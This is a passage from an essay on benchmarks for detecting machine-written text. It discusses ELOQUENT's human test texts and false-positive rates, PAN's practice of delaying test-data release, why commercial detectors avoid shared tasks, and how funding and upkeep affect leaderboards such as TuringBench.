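The organisers' published list of the 22 human texts behind the ELOQUENT test shows how useful inspection can be. One text is an introduction to language models from 2025, so its date alone can't rule out machine help. The organisers say they took each text either from a source with a documented version from before 2020 or directly from its author, so for this text readers have to trust its author.

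The overview also reports that detectors wrongly flagged these human texts about 15% of the time, and attributes all of these errors to two texts, the introduction and an extract from the Maastricht Treaty. But two of 22 texts can produce a false-positive rate of at most 9%, so some detectors must have flagged others too.

PAN mainly addresses the problem by delaying the release of test data. PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026) says that some tasks release theirs only after the conference, and PAN publishes the code for its baselines and scoring. Once a test text is published, however, it can enter a later detector's training data. PAN never openly released the 2024 test texts, which allowed it to reuse 545 of them in 2025. Those texts could have been used to compare results across the two years if PAN had also rerun the 2024 software on each text individually.

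### Detectors that don't enter

Companies that sell detectors have reasons not to enter shared tasks. PAN asks for a working copy of the software, which a company may not want to hand over, and a poor public result could drive away customers. Some enter anyway. Condrey works for WritersLogic, and a team named after a commercial plagiarism checker came third in 2026. No team in Thorat's ranking is named after GPTZero or Pangram, although it isn't always clear from a team's name who is behind it.

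An organiser can test closed detectors without their owners' help, as Dugan and colleagues did with four of them for RAID, but has to buy access again for every later update.

### Keeping a test alive

All of these arrangements depend on a few people continuing to do the work. PAN's 2026 overview acknowledges partial support from a European Commission project and the German Research Foundation, and such grants run for a fixed time. Technical problems can also cause delays, as in 2025, when PAN extended its software deadline by three days because of server problems.

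Even a popular task may not continue: the collaboration subtask drew 22 teams in 2025 but didn't return in 2026. In ELOQUENT, only five of the 49 teams that registered in 2025 submitted anything. Its organisers said they would look into keeping the task open all year, which would also let people add text from a new model soon after its release.

TuringBench's leaderboard came closest to the shared ranking that attribution still lacks, because its team ran the submitted methods itself. Such a ranking gets no new entries once nobody runs the submissions, even if the web page stays up. It is unclear whether anyone still runs them for TuringBench, and a new entry would be scored only on text from models no later than GPT-3.
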